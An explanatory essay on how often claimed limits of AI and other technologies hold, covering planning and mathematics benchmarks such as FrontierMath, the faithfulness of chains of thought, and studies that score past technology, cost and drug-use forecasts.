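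The claim that the limit was "fundamental" has held up less well. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the failures came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He cited no repeat of the experiment and said it would be interesting to do one. Planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues provide some independent support. In them, GPT-5 wrote a correct 1,729-step plan for a problem about lifts, which is longer than the solution for 10 disks, though lift problems are also repetitive. Apple's measurements were probably sound for many puzzles and models of early 2025, but they were too narrow to establish a limit for the whole line of models.

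### Research mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. The benchmark contains hundreds of new problems in advanced mathematics. Each has a single exact answer, often a very long number, so a computer can check it and it is almost impossible to guess.

When Epoch launched FrontierMath, models solved about 2 percent of the problems. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, looked at some of them and expected them to resist AI for at least several years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by a mathematician who later wrote problems for Epoch, recalls a general feeling that the set "would be safe for years" and that scores would not pass 5 percent. That account is retrospective, but it agrees with what Tao said at the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*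 (2026) reports that GPT-5 had reached 24.83 percent by September 2025.

Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its 50 problems as short research projects, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of them "for decades". The best early score was about 5 percent. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a system of the same name had solved 23 of 48 problems, with no limit on how often it could call its underlying model. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

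The scores are not perfectly comparable because Epoch found errors in many of its problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. A model that finds the right answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so some early scores may have been too low.

OpenAI's access to the problems is a further complication. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that the company had nearly all the original problems and solutions, although Epoch held back 50 for independent testing. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But leaked answers can't explain all of the progress. Epoch's own staff entered the problems when they tested *AI co-mathematician*, and the developers never saw them.

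These predictions failed in a different way from the claim about planning. Kambhampati's group could say that reasoning models were a changed system, but a forecast that problems will resist AI for years covers any system people build in those years, including redesigned ones. The problems Tao expected to resist AI for "several years" did so for less than two, if the harder Tier 4 problems are a fair guide to the ones he saw. Epoch said only that some problems might resist AI for "decades", so its forecast was not strictly false, but the last of them was solved after 14 months.

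### What a solved benchmark shows

People who doubted these abilities can accept the high scores as real and still argue that a benchmark samples only a small part of an ability. A model may have learned the type of problem on the test without learning to plan, adapt or reason in general.

Kambhampati still holds a version of it. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the chain of thought mainly makes a correct answer easier to retrieve. His laboratory found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when the researchers replaced its correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones. Another team found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by leading open models had hardly any effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

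These experiments are good evidence that a chain of thought may not describe how a model reaches its answer, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the model can reach it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that the difference matters in practice because people can trust a system further if it gets the right answer for the right reason. This is most important where nobody can check the result.

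An unsolved problem is a stronger test than a benchmark because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. One result doesn't prove a general ability, but it shows that at least some of the model's mathematical skill extends beyond benchmarks.

The reply also applies differently to success and failure. A model that solves every small Blocksworld problem might still fail on other problems, so its success doesn't show that it is a general planner. If a model fails many of them, researchers can conclude that it is not a general planner, but only after ruling out other causes. The Tower of Hanoi and ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can also fail because of an output limit or a harness.

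The reply is most useful when it leads to a new test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks, ten of them impossible. The models recognised the impossible ones in fewer than 10 percent of attempts. On the solvable tasks, the best combination of model and prompting method succeeded 78 percent of the time when it wrote out a whole plan, but no agent that acted step by step succeeded more than 40 percent of the time.

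In this test, acting step by step should never be harder than planning everything in advance, because an agent could read the task, make a complete plan and then carry it out. But the agents made changes much more often than they checked the current state, and a single forbidden action ended the attempt. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was old and small by then, so the study is weak evidence about the best systems.

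Recognising that a goal is impossible requires knowing that no sequence of actions can reach it, which is different from knowing whether the next action is allowed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, which tested models on 1,040 questions about planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single actions and their effects, but made little difference to answers about which situations are reachable or which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point. The models tested were open models with at most 27 billion weights, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

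There is less evidence about the leading models, but some of it supports the same conclusion. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests whether models can find and combine the right tools from a very large collection over many turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outperformed the ordinary planners on the competition problems, came first with 77 percent, and most other models scored below 60 percent.

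## How often forecasts and claimed limits hold when they are counted

A few well-known cases can't show how often claimed limits hold, because anyone can choose cases that suit a thesis. Some researchers have instead scored whole sets of old forecasts. The forecasts' success rates range from 14 to 76 percent, partly because the researchers defined success differently. Nearly all of these were forecasts that something would happen by a certain date, so they are only indirect evidence about claims that something could not be done.

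### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how a panel rated the list.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. A 3 meant that the innovation had not arrived but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent passed. The panel gave some of its best ratings to forecasts of business computer use and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some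 of its worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one in favour, or 83 percent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a higher probability than that. He admits that the wording allows a milder reading, but they would be overconfident on that reading too.

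Someone who said in 1967 that none of the 100 innovations would arrive by 2000 would have been right in about 55 cases. That count depends on which innovations Kahn and Wiener chose to list, and more cautious forecasters would have left out hibernation, so it doesn't measure how reliable sceptics are. It also doesn't show that any of the innovations that failed to arrive by 2000 was impossible.

### Arriving early, late or never

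*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018).

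Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, the horizon is 24 years and the margin about seven, so the event had to occur between roughly 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti, who scored forecasts of their own, asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. The two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same forecast:

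| When the technology arrives | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | wrong | right |
| 2019 | right | right |
| 2026 | right | wrong |
| never | wrong | wrong |

A forecast that puts an event too late is a mild version of a false limit, because it underestimates the technology. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters who got the timing wrong put events too late as often as too early, so those in their sample had no general tendency to promise too much.

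Kott and Perconti took their 81 statements from 1990s publications about warfare in 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an army project and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, with at least four assessing each one. They gave a statement a score of 1 if a developed country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. Partly true statements got a fraction.

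The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar division, with about 80 percent of the computer and communication forecasts correct and fewer than about half of those in other fields. He suggested that people in 1967 could already see computers steadily getting better and cheaper.

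Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory, and they concluded that such forecasts could help manage research spending, which gave them some interest in a high score. A more serious problem for the study of limits is that they removed the forecasts' conditions. If a source said a technology might be available by 2020 provided that other research went well, they rewrote it to say the technology would be available. This made the forecasts easier to score, but the results can't show whether forecasts failed because their conditions weren't met.

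### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser asked how far Open Philanthropy could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that we can learn very little about this from the existing studies, including all of those above.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, scoring a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 requires deciding what counts as reliable. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records.

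Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Being right half the time is a terrible result for someone who claimed 90 percent confidence, but a good one if they claimed 50. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody had made definite plans to check their forecasts.

The lack of a baseline is probably the most damaging problem. Anyone can score well by predicting easy things, so a score means little without knowing how an educated guess or a simple extension of past trends would have done. For example, one of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, taken from a book published in 2000, is that computers will be widely used on the battlefield. Hardly anyone would have disagreed at the time. Fye and colleagues compared their forecasts with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing.

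He also commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts from the team behind Fye's paper, by then at Bryce Space and Technology, but found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. Philip Tetlock's forecasting research avoided most of these problems by using precise questions with known odds of guessing right. But few of its ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his main results in 2005, and most forecasts in his later project looked only one to six months ahead.

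### Extending a cost curve

A mechanical rule avoids several of these difficulties because researchers can apply it to old data and see how it would have performed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each technology, they started from past years, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and assumed it would continue, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

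In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. Two errors then build up. The shocks accumulate, and any mistake in the estimated trend is repeated every year. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/m

The first part of the sum comes from the shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. With five years of data (m = 5), the sum is 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of the sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With 33 years of data, the sum at twenty years falls from 100 to 32.

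The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were larger overall. Farmer and Lafond explained this by supposing that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. They then forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10 percent a year and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their rounded figures give approximately these results, in 2013 dollars:

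| Year | Middle forecast | Range with a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64 to $0.86 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 |

The range for 2030 is wide, but Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much then as in 2013.

How long a limit based on cost holds depends on how fast the cost falls. If a technology costs ten times too much for some use and its cost falls by 10 percent a year, it will remain too expensive for about 22 years. The limit would hold much longer for a technology whose cost hardly changes. The price of coal, for example, has gone up and down for 150 years without a lasting trend.

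Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They used each technology's full record to decide, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They report that their basic results didn't depend on which data they included, but the study still covers only technologies that turned out to improve. It would not have helped experts who expected nuclear power to get cheaper. For several decades, their cost forecasts for American plants were too low by a factor of about three.

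Cost also differs from capability. No one could have determined from a steady fall in transistor prices whether a computer could translate a sentence.

### New uses for 83 drugs

Drugs allow a more direct test of whether an original purpose limits later use, because regulators record what each drug is for when it reaches the market. In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio examined 83 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1998 and 2000. They used a medical database to find every use that had emerged by 2013, excluding those the database classed as ineffective.

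The researchers measured how far a new use was from the original one by locating both in the standard international classification of diseases, which has 17 main branches. A use on a different main branch counted as distant. This method sometimes misleads, because a drug for cancer pain may be listed under cancer. Two people therefore also examined how the drug worked and what the diseases had in common for each pair of uses. They confirmed about 71 percent of the distant uses as exaptations.

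On closer examination, 179 of the 430 later uses (42 percent) were exaptations. The rest were mostly extensions to similar conditions. The researchers also classed about 20 uses as radical, meaning that they provided a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that previously had poor treatments or none. About 95 percent of those were exaptations.

The new uses were unevenly spread. Of the 83 drugs, 46 had no exaptations, while thalidomide alone had 45, a quarter of the total. A German company introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1956 and withdrew it after it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a patient with a painful complication of leprosy to help him sleep, and the complication itself cleared up. Doctors later found uses for it in AIDS and in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

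Limits inferred from a drug's original purpose were found to be wrong much more often when the claim was broad. A prediction that a drug would never be useful outside its original field would have been false for 37 of the 83 drugs, or 45 percent, within about 15 years. It would nearly always have seemed right to predict that a drug would not treat one particular new disease. The classification has 999 basic disease codes, so there are about 83,000 drug-disease pairs, and only 430 later uses emerged. Even if some uses cover several codes, that is around one pair in 200. Doctors never tried most of the other pairs, so nobody knows how many more would have worked.

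The researchers also left out two drugs, which they describe as withdrawn over safety concerns. The molecules stayed the same, so the figures don't measure how much further a redesigned product might move from its original purpose. They probably also understate how often people are wrong when they use original purpose to judge technologies that engineers can rebuild.

### Forecasts about AI

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was also wrong.

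In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since his remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, but Hinton had extended a forecast about that capability to the whole job.

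In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' answers looked much like everyone else's. All the predictions that had come due by 2012 were wrong. Predictions for later dates could not yet be scored, so the collection is stronger evidence that early predictors were too optimistic than that predictors have a constant bias.

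Forecasts about particular benchmarks, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 percent. That month, Google announced a model that scored 50.3 percent, a level the forecasters had not expected until about 2025. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberately altered pictures.

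One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave this a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, gave it 2.3 percent. When the institute reviewed the forecasts in 2025, AI systems had just reached that standard.

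A probability of 2.3 percent is close to a claim that something will not happen, so these answers are nearer to claimed limits than most forecasts in the older studies. But they cover only a few questions from a few years of unusually fast progress. A dated forecast is also weaker than a claim of impossibility, since the superforecasters could think gold in 2025 very unlikely and still believe that an AI system could win it later.

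The two kinds of error may have a common explanation. Simon's 1965 forecast covered all human work, so it was wrong as long as machines failed at any part of it. A benchmark forecast covers one narrow task, which developers can work on directly once it becomes a well-known target. Muehlhauser suggested in a 2016 overview of AI timelines that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because people have stronger incentives to reach a capability than to use a particular method. If so, doubts about one method are a weak reason to doubt the capability. These examples fit that explanation but are too few to test it.

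### Scoring claims that something cannot be done

Only five of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements are negative, and all five come from the same book, Michael O'Hanlon's *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*. They say that by 2020:

- no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons;
- none would carry electromagnetic guns;
- armies would have no battery-driven battlefield vehicles;
- tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s;
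- networks would not have the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield.

Kott and Perconti don't score these five forecasts separately. The fourth was right about the main American tank, which had become heavier. The fifth was wrong, since American troops were watching live video from drones years before 2018. Five statements by one author are not enough to estimate a success rate, and they are forecasts for a certain date, not claims about what is possible.

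Kott and Perconti also describe a more balanced study, in which researchers in 1981 forecast that nine possible developments in mental health care would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts, or 72 percent, had proved right. Kott and Perconti report only the total, though a separate figure for the nine negative forecasts would be useful here. Mental health care also depends on laws and budgets as much as on technology.

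A proper count of claimed limits would have to start from a source not chosen for its mistakes, such as every article in certain engineering journals over a fixed period. Readers who didn't know the outcomes would pick out each statement that a system could not do something or could not exceed some level. They would record its date, its exact wording, the reason given for it, any conditions, and whether it concerned one device or the whole lineage. Other people would then judge whether each limit had held, because a reader who already knew that a limit had not held could easily decide that its author had meant only the devices of the time.

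A claimed limit with no end date can never be finally confirmed. One stated in 1990 that still holds in 2026 may be broken in 2030, so the share of limits that "held" would depend on when the researchers looked. A better measure would be how many had been broken within five, ten and twenty years of being stated. Medical researchers handle the same problem in survival studies when some patients are still alive.

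If half of all claimed limits are overcome within 20 years, a random sample of 100 would estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. To compare limits based on purpose, present design, physical law and cost, researchers would need about 100 of each for an equally accurate estimate of each share.

Anyone counting how often claimed limits hold would also need to record whether people had seriously tried to pass them. Otherwise, a false claim that persuaded everyone to give up would count as a correct one.
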